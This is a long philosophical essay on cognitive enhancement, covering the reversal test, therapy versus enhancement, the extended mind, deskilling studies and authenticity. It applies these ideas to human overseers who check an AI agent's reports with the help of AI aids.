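People who object to enhancement often treat the present level of human ability as about right. Bostrom and Ord (2006) challenge this in *The Reversal Test*. They would ask anyone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. Most say no, which commits them to thinking that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse.

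A local optimum is a level of intelligence from which a small change in either direction would make the consequences worse. There are usually few such levels, and at almost any other level, a small change in one direction would make the consequences better. It would be a coincidence if humanity were at a local optimum now, so anyone who believes it is should explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

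Status quo bias is common. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service, to choose between combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2% preferred the service they had, and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% preferred the service they had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

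Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that could pass the test:

- Evolution may have set the trait at its best level. They accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence, because modern life makes demands that life on the savanna did not.
- The change may cost more than it is worth. This could justify keeping American units of measurement. With intelligence, however, society would pay the costs once and keep the benefits.
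- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. They reply that greater intelligence would also help people to foresee and avert disasters.
- Some philosophers hold that we have duties only to people who exist or will exist whatever we do, so that we have no duty to create cleverer people. But existing people would also benefit from becoming a little cleverer themselves, or from having cleverer people around them.

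Bostrom and Ord strengthen the case by imagining a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for it, and surely people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than people are today. Nobody would add new poison to prevent this. If the result is good when people reach it this way, they argue, it would also be good to reach it directly.

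*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) gives the best reply. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a new version that had done better in blind tastings. Customers objected because they did not want to lose the old drink, not because they disliked the taste of the new one. Nebel argues that it can be rational to favour a valuable thing that already exists over a possible replacement. Someone with this reason can oppose change in both directions without claiming that the present state is optimal. But the reply works only if the existing thing is worth keeping. A reader's familiar way of working through a text might be, but it's hard to say the same of a tendency to overlook errors.

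Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought. The test does not rule out using the line between therapy and enhancement to divide a budget. An insurer can agree that everyone would be better off with a sharper memory and still decline to pay for it, because the money would do more for people with dementia. The test counts against treating the present level of human cognition as ideal, but the insurer's decision does not depend on that view.

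### One program, two overseers

Suppose Ines and Paul both check research reports written by an AI agent, using the same software. Ines is dyslexic, and the software reads the reports aloud to her. Paul reads easily, but once he thinks a report is right, he looks mainly for evidence that supports it. The software detects this and shows him the strongest evidence against the report.

On the disease-based account, Ines has a diagnosable condition and Paul does not. If his employer paid only for aids that treat a diagnosed condition, Paul would have reason to seek a diagnosis, and software companies would have reason to promote one. "Severe confirmation bias" might then become a disorder, much as extreme shortness did.

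It is unclear how the professional domain account applies to AI aids. Doctors control access to growth hormone, but nobody has to prescribe software, and overseeing AI is too new an occupation to have settled standards. Once most overseers used a bias checker, it would presumably become standard equipment, and the line between therapy and enhancement would move without anyone having justified the change.

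On the normal function account, correcting Paul's confirmation bias is an enhancement, however many errors it prevents, because the bias is typical of human beings. If Paul were more biased than most people, the software would count as therapy until his bias fell to the average, and as enhancement after that. This is awkward, because a company that funded only therapy would have to turn the correction off at that point, like the wheelchair that stops when a walker would tire. Yet ordinary bias can do real damage in this job. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers who researched an AI's wrong answers grew more confident in them.

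Ines's case isn't simple either. The software lets her do the job another way, without restoring her ability to read. If it read to her faster than most people can read, it would take her beyond the normal range and so resemble a therapeutic enhancement. Erler and Müller would also ask whether the software changes her own abilities or is merely a useful tool, a distinction that matters for Paul too.

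On the welfarist account, the software enhances Paul only if it makes his own life go better. It might not, because he may work more slowly, feel less sure of himself, and annoy his manager by rejecting more reports. The people who benefit are those who would otherwise have relied on a false result. The welfarists can still say that Paul should use the software, since they allow other values to count. But their definition is meant to identify what is good for the person enhanced, which is not the main reason to give an overseer an aid.

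The reversal test is more useful here. Nobody thinks that overseers would do better work if they were more biased, so anyone who opposes making them less biased has to explain why the present amount is best. Evolution can't be the explanation, since our ancestors did not review the work of AI agents. The burden of changing is small if Paul can switch the software off. The most plausible objection is that the software might mislead him, for example by presenting weak evidence as strong. But that is a reason to object to a particular program, not to value Paul's bias.

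### What is normal for an overseer?

The normal function account compares a person's abilities with what is typical for humans. An overseer's abilities can also be compared with at least two other standards, what the role requires and what it takes to review the AI system in question.

Suppose that the agent's reports contain 100 serious errors a year, and a typical adult would catch 40. The company expects its overseers to catch 60, but the reports are safe to use only if someone catches 90. Paul catches 40 unaided, 60 with a simple aid and 80 with a better one. With these invented figures, we would sort the two aids into therapy and enhancement differently under each of the three standards.

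| Standard for "normal" | Paul unaided: 40 | With the simple aid: 60 | With the better aid: 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human ability (40) | Normal | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| What the role requires (60) | Below normal | Normal | Enhanced |
| What the system demands (90) | Below normal | Below normal | Below normal |

Paul needs no help by the standard of typical human ability, but the company would be making a serious mistake if it concluded that nothing was missing, because 60 errors a year would get through. A company can use this standard to predict how well someone recruited without special selection will perform, but not to judge whether that is good enough.

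Measuring Paul against the standard his role requires makes more sense. Many drivers need glasses to meet the legal eyesight standard, and nobody asks whether their short sight is typical for their age. Likewise, it does not matter whether an overseer misses errors because of dyslexia, tiredness or ordinary human bias. The simple aid brings Paul up to the standard, so it needs no more justification than a driver's glasses.

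What counts as an improvement also depends on the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but lead an airline pilot to make more mistakes. An aid that made Paul more suspicious might make him better at checking safety claims but worse at choosing between promising research proposals.

But whoever decides what the role requires may choose a standard that people can easily meet. If overseers or their employers set it by custom, it has the same problem as the standard in the professional domain account. In the example, the company's standard of 60 has nothing to do with whether the reports are safe to use.

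The right standard for deciding whether to rely on the system's work is what the system demands of the person checking it. Even with the better aid, Paul does not meet that standard. If a new version of the agent made subtler errors, and he could catch only 20 of them unaided, he would fall further below the standard without having changed at all.

The gap is between Paul's abilities and the task, which does not mean he has a deficiency in the medical sense. The company can close it by improving his abilities or by changing the task. It could give the agent simpler tasks, make the agent show more of its work, or stop using the agent's reports for decisions that matter. Earp and colleagues cite the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that when people's capacities do not suit their surroundings, it is often better to change the surroundings than the people. Some AI aids already do this. In Li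 and colleagues' example of a debate over a research paper, the overseer has to check a few studies instead of a whole literature, so the task becomes easier, though the overseer's ability may stay the same.

### The floor, the ceiling and fair accommodation

Without a line between therapy and enhancement, an employer still has to decide whom to help first. Holtug suggests that we have a reason to help anyone who is badly off through no fault of their own, and that the reason is stronger the worse off they are. Severely ill children therefore come before short ones, and no one has to classify the help as therapy or enhancement. He argues that the reason still applies after a person reaches a decent minimum, because people's lives can improve in small steps and any cut-off would be arbitrary.

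This kind of priority can favour enhancement over doing nothing. The bioethicist Keisha Ray has proposed letting healthy students from poor backgrounds use stimulants, because society has failed to improve their schools. Jotterand (2018), in *Childhood Brain Development, the Educational Achievement Gap, and Cognitive Enhancement*, objects that a biological remedy for a social problem lets citizens avoid asking how the problem arose. A government that bought AI tutors for poor schools instead of hiring teachers would invite much the same objection, even though AI tutors do not alter children's brain chemistry.

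Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk by the chief executive of a company that makes AI research tools, draws a related distinction between projects that raise the floor and those that raise the ceiling. Raising the floor means making everyone better at reasoning, for instance by using AI to add missing context to misleading social media posts. Raising the ceiling means helping people understand things nobody can understand now, for instance by exploring far more possible futures than a human analyst could.

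The floor in this sense is not the line between illness and health, since most people who read a misleading post are perfectly healthy. Nor is it quite the same as Holtug's priority, because a poor reasoner may have a very good life. For most public uses, raising the floor still seems the better aim, as small improvements would reach a great many people. (Whether the people who most need such tools would get them is a separate problem.)

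Oversight is different because helping weaker overseers catch up with the best may not be enough. In the example, the reports are safe only if someone catches 90 errors. If the best unaided overseer catches 70, raising everyone else to 70 will not make the reports safe. The company needs at least some overseers to do better than the best can do unaided, or it needs a system that demands less of them. It should give the best aid to whoever will catch the most errors with it, who may well be someone already good at the job.

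This reasoning would be unfair to Ines if it were the only kind the company used. Suppose that software that reads the reports aloud helps her catch as many errors as her colleagues do, while spending the same money on Paul would catch slightly more. Ines still has a claim that Paul lacks, because without the software the format of the reports would exclude her from a job whose real work, judging research, she can do as well as anyone, and Paul faces no such barrier. The case for correcting his bias rests on the interests of the people who will rely on the reports, so it would disappear if the reports stopped mattering to anyone.

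The difference would also matter in an exam to certify overseers. If the exam tests judgment, reading the questions aloud to Ines removes an obstacle unrelated to judgment, but showing Paul the evidence he has overlooked does part of the test for him. The examiners could reasonably allow only the first, unless they want to know how well Paul judges with the software he will have at work.

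## Does an AI aid improve the person or only the result?

Paul, the overseer in the earlier example, catches 40 of the 100 serious errors in a year's reports when he works alone and 60 with a simple aid. His employer may care only that he catches 60. But we can't tell from that figure whether Paul has become a better judge of research or whether the software catches the extra 20 errors for him without improving his judgment.

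### Enhancements and tools

Erler and Müller explain that writers on enhancement often distinguish enhancements from mere tools. An enhancement helps people get a result by changing how their body or mind works, whereas a tool can help them get the same result without changing them. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on a calculator gets the right answer but is no better at arithmetic, because the calculator did the multiplication.

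Erler and Müller suspect that most AI aids of the near future will be tools in this sense. They therefore propose a wider category, intellectual augmentation, for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance beyond the normal, whether or not it changes the person. The category includes a headset that stimulates the wearer's brain to keep them focused, and one that only beeps when the wearer's attention drifts. All cognitive enhancements fall into this category, but a calculator or an AI adviser may belong to it without being an enhancement.

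They argue that aids of this second sort raise more worries about inauthenticity and mental atrophy. People who get finished moral verdicts from an adviser don't have to work things out themselves, so their own moral reasoning does not improve and may weaken from lack of practice. Full enhancements change the person, so they are more likely to raise worries about safety and interference with the brain.

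This seems right about advisers that hand over answers, but the risk of atrophy depends on how much of the work an aid leaves to its user. Like a calculator, a Socratic assistant does not act directly on the brain, but its users have to do the reasoning themselves. Stimulants also complicate the distinction. They count as enhancements because they change how a person's mind works, but the change wears off with the dose. An aid can therefore alter a person without improving them for long, and schools and employers usually care about lasting improvement.

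### The extended mind

Some philosophers argue that a tool can be part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in imagination takes a player about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the rotation on the screen replaces one they would otherwise do in their heads.

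Clark and Chalmers also describe a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer, and they expect us to count the implant's rotations as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that its machinery lies outside the skull. We can't appeal to that difference without assuming that minds stop at the skull, which is the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when it happens elsewhere, which philosophers call the parity principle.

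Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. We would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook guides his actions as her memory guides hers.

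If we say that Otto believed beforehand only that the address was in the notebook, we should also say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, which adds a pointless step to the explanation. The risk of the notebook being stolen doesn't matter either, since surgery or heavy drinking could interfere with Inga's memory.

The philosopher Gertler separates the argument's claim about processing from its more contentious claim about belief. A calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses would illustrate the claim about processing, and Otto's notebook would illustrate the claim about belief. Most aids for overseers resemble the calculator because they process new material rather than store what the overseer already accepts.

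Not every useful object becomes part of a mind. In a later defence of the argument, Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, gives three rough conditions:

- The person can count on having the resource and typically uses it.
- The person accepts what it provides more or less automatically, without the scrutiny they would give to other people's opinions.
- The person can easily get the information when they need it.

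Otto's notebook meets all three conditions. A book in Clark's home library does not qualify. Neither does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically accept what they find there.

### Trust and the duty to check

An AI critic on Paul's computer can easily meet the conditions of availability and easy access for being part of his mind. Near-automatic acceptance is harder, because the company pays Paul to check things. The critic remains a tool if he examines each alleged fault before acting on it. If he accepts its list as readily as he accepts his own memories, it may count as part of his mind, but he has stopped overseeing whatever it covers. Debate cannot meet this condition, because the two debaters contradict each other and no judge can automatically accept both.

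Defenders of the extended mind could reply that everyone has to take something on trust. Paul doesn't check that his eyes are reading the figures correctly, and after long experience he might reasonably trust a program in the same way to find the passage that a report cites. This reply works for tasks on which someone has established that the program is almost never wrong, but not for a verdict on whether the whole report is sound, because overseers who could easily establish how often such verdicts are right would have little need of the aid. Accepting advice readily can also make people's judgments worse. In Rahman and colleagues' study, consultants who were wrong talked many judges out of correct answers.

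### Objections to the extended mind

Clark discusses two other objections to the thesis, both by the philosophers Adams and Aizawa. They say that the words in a notebook have meaning only by convention, while mental states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that people can reason by imagining overlapping circles that stand for groups of things, and the meaning of those circles is conventional too. Adams and Aizawa also point out that human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, and that notebooks, photo albums and tattoos are unlikely to share these patterns. Clark suspects that the processes inside a brain differ from one another as much as they differ from a notebook.

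*The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, contrasts the extended mind with its main rival, embedded cognition. On the embedded view, objects outside the body can influence thinking without becoming part of it. Someone who holds this view can agree that Otto could not manage without his notebook and still say that his mind is in his head.

Vold and Hernández-Orallo's *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health* reports the complaint that Clark and Chalmers's conditions are so loose that they would make everything a person reads on the internet part of their mind. It also notes that the parity principle, which asks whether we would call a process thinking if it happened in a head, suits aids that make up for a deficit, such as Otto's notebook, better than it suits enhancement. If no human head could do what the aid does, the principle's defenders have to imagine a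 Martian whose head could. Many of them now argue instead that a person and an object can form one mind by doing different jobs that fit together closely.

Generative AI, which produces new text, images and other material, is harder still to fit into the theory. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) argue in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that the usual conditions assume a passive object, like a notebook. They describe a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements during a game. The player may feel in full control while the racket makes some of the choices. Effortless use of an ordinary racket is a sign of mastery, but with the smart one it may mean only that the player hasn't noticed the interference. Chalmers himself has suggested that a system like ChatGPT may work too independently to count as an extension of its user's mind.

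### Acting as if enhanced

Another view in this literature, which doesn't depend on where the mind ends, is that AI can let people behave as if they were enhanced without improving their own abilities. In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. An employee of its developer, DeepMind, placed its stones on the board. If he had received the moves through a hidden earpiece, onlookers would have taken him for the best player in the world. On this view, he would still have been no better at Go than before.

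The same description fits a student who hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote. It is less of a criticism of groups, because the intelligence of a well-run organisation does not belong to any single member. Paul's company might be satisfied if Paul and his software together performed like one excellent reviewer, but it would still need to know how much of that performance depended on the software, in case the software failed or gave bad advice.

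### A test with three measurements

The company can find out by measuring Paul's performance before he starts using the aid, while he is using it, and again without it after a period of use. The table gives invented results for three aids that look equally good while Paul is using them.

| Errors caught out of 100 | Unaided before | With the aid | Unaided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aid that teaches | 40 | 60 | 55 |
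| An aid that only substitutes | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| An aid that erodes skill | 40 | 60 | 30 |

Each aid helps Paul catch 20 more errors. With the teaching aid, he still catches 15 of those extra 20 when he works alone again, so most of the improvement is now his own. With the substitute, he keeps none of the improvement. The eroding aid leaves him catching 10 fewer errors than if he had never used it.

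Vold and Hernández-Orallo define a cognitive extender as something closely linked to its user whose removal takes away all of the benefit it gave, or more. The substitute fits this definition because Paul no longer catches any of the 20 extra errors without it. The eroding aid also fits, because he catches 30 fewer errors without it. The teaching aid does not, because he catches only 5 fewer. The definition therefore excludes the aid that has most improved Paul's own judgment, so whether something is part of a person's mind is a separate question from whether it has made the person better.

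A stimulant would probably look like the substitute in this test, because its effect ends with the dose. The test measures how much of an improvement lasts, whether it comes from a drug, a course of study or software, so it does not separate enhancements from tools.

An aid that erodes Paul's own skill can also make his aided performance worse over time. Suppose Paul finds 40 of 100 errors himself and the software finds a third of the 60 he misses, for a total of 60. If his own score falls to 30 and the software still finds a third of what he misses, the total falls to about 53, even though the software works as well as before. The company should therefore repeat the measurement with the aid as well as without it.

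The reports in the test must be equally difficult each time, and Paul must not have seen the errors before. A test of learners also needs a comparison group, because they would have improved anyway. If a trainee's unaided score rises from 40 to 45 while colleagues without the aid go from 40 to 55, the trainee has learned something but has missed a chance to learn more.

The test can also miss an improvement in how well someone uses the aid. Clowes and colleagues give the example of Anna, an architect who deserves much of the credit for what she produces with design software because she uses it skillfully. Paul might likewise learn which of the critic's complaints to believe. That skill wouldn't show when he worked alone, but the company could measure it by planting false complaints among the real ones and counting how many he rejected.

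### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

Some of the most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (margin of error 11% to 47%).

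The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients, the season or the clinics could explain some of the fall. The rate with AI is another reason for caution, because Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports it as 25.3%, which is lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI. If AI generally helps, as numerous trials have found, either the doctors had already lost much of their skill or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

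*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers planned all three measurements from the start. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers, and six had done more. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

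| Doctors | Unaided before | With AI | Unaided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it, and all seven found polyps at a higher rate than before. It made no significant difference to the experienced doctors. After the inexperienced doctors stopped using it, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before, once the researchers allowed for differences between them. Compared with their own earlier rates, two did better, three did worse and two stayed about the same. The group as a whole seems to have kept more than half of its gain, but this is mostly because two doctors with fairly high rates performed 244 of the 476 procedures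 in the last phase, while three others performed only 56 between them. For the inexperienced doctors, the AI looks like the substitute in the invented example.

The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the margin of error on the odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, which overlaps with the Polish range. The results for the inexperienced doctors account for differences between doctors but not between patients. The inexperienced doctors' last group of patients was older (a median age of 61, up from 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down from 26%). The doctors found more polyps in older patients and fewer in patients with that disease, so the change in patients could have hidden some loss of skill.

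The inexperienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase. Time in the study had no significant effect on their results, but there was no comparison group who never used AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved without it.

The two studies also tested slightly different things. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI because the researchers had removed it, whereas the Polish doctors did some colonoscopies without AI at centres where it was in regular use. People who are used to having help may pay less attention without it, even if they can do the job well when they have to rely on themselves. A lapse of attention is no better for the patient than a loss of skill, but it may be easier to correct.

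### Students and programmers

Experiments on people learning something new usually have the comparison group that the colonoscopy studies lack. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In mathematics lessons, pupils practised with their usual books and notes, a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or a tutoring version set up to give hints instead of answers. They then took an exam without any of these aids.

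During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, and pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the books-only group.

Pupils who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but, as far as the exam could show, learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The tutor's hints prevented the harm seen with the ordinary chatbot without adding a lasting benefit. The chatbot's users may have missed some of what the others learned that day, rather than lost a skill they already had.

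The experiment covered a few lessons in one school, and students took the exam soon after practicing, so it didn't measure the effects of a year's use. The chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023 that often made mistakes on the problems. A current model would give better answers, but that might only make copying more tempting.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. That group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults in code, which is close to what an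 overseer of AI-written software has to do.

Programmers who handed the coding over to the assistant did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas or questioned it about the code it had written did much better. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have been more curious and might have learned more under any conditions. The study was also small and covered a single library. It tested people immediately, so it does not show whether the group with AI would have caught up after a few weeks on a real project.

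Neither experiment involved people checking an AI system's work, and research on debate and AI critics has mostly left out the third measurement. Carro and colleagues came closest when they asked some people a related question after a debate, but that tested whether people had learned about the topic, not whether they had become better judges. We therefore don't know whether judging a hundred AI debates makes someone better or worse at judging an argument alone.

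### Is losing a skill a fair price?

Even if an aid erodes a skill, the loss may be worth accepting. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who wants to invest his retirement savings but does not want to learn how to invest. He leaves most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spends his time on things he finds more rewarding. His investment skills stay undeveloped, but there seems to be no good reason to criticise him for that.

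Clark and Chalmers give another reason not to worry. Children and trainees learn with language, books and instruments, and their brains develop in ways that rely on them. On this view, what a person can do without equipment has no special importance, as long as the equipment is available when they need it.

The arithmetic can support this attitude. With the aid that erodes his skill, Paul catches 60 errors when the software is working and 30 when it is not. He would have caught 40 if he had never used it. If the errors are spread evenly over the year, he catches more with the aid than without it as long as the software is available more than a third of the time. If the aid almost never fails, the decline in Paul's unaided score might seem a small loss.

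Erler and Müller don't think this reasoning covers everything. Someone who always deferred to an AI on serious moral choices, and could only repeat its reasons, would fail to develop an important part of themselves. But they think many aids avoid the problem, because a user can weigh an adviser's reasons before following its advice, or use a Socratic assistant instead.

A more practical reason for overseers to keep a skill is that they need it to check the aid. Theodore doesn't need to understand investing to compare his savings with the market from time to time and change advisers if the results are poor. Paul often has no such independent result to look at, because an error that both he and the software miss may not be discovered until someone has relied on the report. If his own ability declines, he is less likely to notice that the software has begun to miss things.

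The company doesn't have to preserve every skill Paul had before. He could forget how to format a bibliography without harming his oversight. But he needs to stay able to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and regular work on reports without the software would give him practice. If some of those reports contained known errors, the company would also have its third measurement.

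## Is a judgment reached with an AI's help still the person's own?

Suppose an AI critic shows Paul a flaw he would never have found on his own in a report. He checks it, agrees, and rejects the report. His skills are intact and the rejection is correct, but someone might still say that the judgment was the critic's and that Paul only passed it on. Opponents of enhancement made a similar complaint about drugs, known as the authenticity objection. It combines two objections, one about the self and one about achievement.

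Concerns about credit and about authenticity can each arise without the other. A student who takes a stimulant before an exam may feel entirely like herself and still deserve less credit for her grade. When a patient comes out of brain surgery with a gentler temper, there is no achievement to credit, but his wife may wonder whether he is still the same person.

### Being true to oneself

People who worry about the self often hold the view, which philosophers call essentialist, that each of us has a core of traits we discover rather than choose, and that we live authentically by staying true to it. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, explain how this view leads to an objection to drugs. If people are most themselves in their natural state, then changing a trait fundamental to someone's identity produces an altered or inauthentic person. They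 cite the bioethicist Carl Elliott as someone with this concern.

On the existentialist view, people create themselves by choosing who to become, and they are authentic when those choices express values they would endorse on reflection. The philosopher David DeGrazia defends enhancement as a possible means of self-creation. Suppose a shy woman decides, after much thought, to take a drug that makes her bolder. An essentialist may say she has covered up her real self, while an existentialist can say that the bold woman is who she chose to be. The existentialist would also object if someone had given her the drug secretly, because she would not have chosen the change.

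In *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005), the bioethicist Erik Parens argues that enthusiasts and critics of enhancement have more in common than they think, because both want people to be true to themselves. According to the Hastings Center's 2014 description of his later book, *Shaping Our Selves*, Parens thinks they disagree because enthusiasts see humans as "creators", whose job is to transform themselves, while critics see them as "creatures", whose job is to affirm what they already are.

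Few philosophers now hold either view in its pure form. There is little reason to think that we have a fixed essence, and nobody creates a self from nothing. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) therefore combine the two views in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. On their account, some parts of a person's character are more or less fixed, but the person can choose which to emphasize and which to play down. Even a large change can be authentic as long as enough stable values and beliefs remain to make sense of it.

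In 2009, Jan-Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel instead argued that a person need not be authentic to be autonomous, so a drug that made a trait less authentic would not necessarily make its user less autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers how an enhancement affects a person's ability to reflect on their commitments. A drug meant to make people more sociable would clearly compromise their authenticity if it also made them conformist or easy for advertisers to manipulate.

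That last concern applies to AI aids more readily than the essentialist one does. A critic that points out errors does not change Paul's temperament, and it is hard to see why using it would conflict with his essence. Gordon (2024), in *Human Enhancement and Augmented Reality*, makes this point about glasses that display information in the wearer's field of view. She argues that our essential traits, whatever they are, are compatible with using tools, and that nobody thinks it inauthentic to read by lamplight.

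### From authentic selves to authentic beliefs

Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, thinks the debate about the true self has reached an impasse. Essentialism suits opponents of enhancement and existentialism suits its supporters, so anyone who starts from either theory appears to assume the conclusion. She proposes asking instead whether a particular belief is authentic. She borrows four conditions that David Wasserman and Matthew Liao had proposed for authentic emotions, and adapts them to beliefs that result from an enhancement:

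- Responsiveness means that the person would typically give up the belief, or at least could, on meeting good reasons against it. A drug that fixed a belief so firmly that evidence couldn't shift it would fail this condition. A drug that only helped someone remember what they had learned would not.
- Non-exclusivity means that the belief does not take up a disproportionate share of the person's attention. Someone who thinks all day about an important appointment tomorrow has a good reason to, so this does not count against the belief.
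- Proportionality means that the person's confidence can rise and fall with the evidence.
- Lack of alienation means that the belief does not leave the person feeling estranged from who they used to be, unless that feeling results from a deliberate choice. Someone who chose to have a brain implant meets this condition even if the new way of thinking feels strange. Someone who received the implant against her will does not.

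These conditions suit AI aids well because these aids mainly affect what people believe. The conditions also give definite answers in some cases. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned an AI consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate, which suggests that their confidence did not follow the evidence.

But responsiveness and proportionality seem to measure how reasonable a belief is, not whose it is. A mother who could never accept that her son was guilty, whatever the evidence, would fail both, yet her belief is clearly her own. A person can also meet all four conditions while leaving the thinking to someone else. A man might believe whatever a well-informed friend tells him about politics. He is willing to change his mind when he meets good evidence against it, and he isn't obsessed or estranged from himself. But if asked why he held a view, he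 could only say that his friend held it. Gordon offers her conditions as necessary and as a first attempt, so she can accept this example. It suggests that owning a judgment also involves some grasp of the reasons for it.

### The cheapened achievement argument

The objection about achievement does not depend on any theory of the self. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, set it out as an argument with two premises:

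1. When people reach an aim by using an enhancer, this undermines their reaching it through substantial effort and ability of their own.
2. The value of an achievement, or the praise it deserves, depends on substantial effort and ability of the person's own.

It follows that using an enhancer undermines the value of the achievement or the praise it deserves.

The second premise is plausible. A climber and a helicopter passenger may enjoy the same view from a summit, but only the climber has achieved anything by getting there. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which opponents of enhancement have defended in different ways.

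Leon Kass thinks enhancers separate performance from effort and so give us easy successes that are not worth having. He also objects that a drug, unlike a teacher's "speech and deeds", acts on a user who "plays no role at all" in the change.

Michael Sandel, who is concerned with agency, says that if a drug explains why someone succeeded, the credit should go "to the pharmacist". This fits a principle that Gordon (2024) takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, that people deserve credit for an outcome in proportion to how much their own character or abilities caused it.

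John Harris and Nicholas Agar, in slightly different ways, connect the value of an achievement with the possibility of failure. We admire a tightrope walker partly because she might fall, and we would have less to admire if an enhancer guaranteed her success.

None of these versions is a strong objection to the drugs people actually take. In the knapsack experiment, people on methylphenidate worked harder than people on placebo, so the drug did not spare them effort. Modafinil's average benefit is so small that, on Feinberg's principle, the pharmacist would get very little credit. No existing drug comes close to guaranteeing success.

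The argument is more persuasive when applied to imaginary drugs. Gordon and colleagues describe two women, Alison and Beth, who are both quick-tempered, intolerant and dishonest. Alison becomes a better person through years of practising altruism, reading and reflecting. Beth can't be bothered to do this, so she takes a pill that immediately gives her the same beliefs, attitudes and habits, as stable and deeply rooted as Alison's. Many people would say that Alison has done something admirable and Beth has not.

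The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that people who think carefully before deciding to take a drug have used the same powers of deliberation that guide ordinary self-improvement, so it is unclear why we should call them passive. This is a reason to give Beth some credit for choosing to change, if she thought about it, but not a reason to give her credit for the patience that the pill produced.

One can also accept the argument and still favour the pill. Gordon and colleagues point out that the conclusion gives us a reason against enhancement only when other things are equal. While Alison works on her character, other people have to put up with her temper and her lies, and they would presumably prefer her to take the pill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument shows at most that we value enhanced and unenhanced achievements for different reasons, not that unenhanced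 ones are better overall.

### Facilitative and determinative aids

Gordon and colleagues' more important reply is that Beth's pill is a misleading example. The pill is a determinative aid, meaning that it produces the outcome by itself. They think realistic aids to moral improvement would be facilitative, meaning that they would help people work things out through their own reflection and effort. The first premise may be true of determinative aids, but it is false of facilitative ones, because they achieve nothing unless the user does much of the work.

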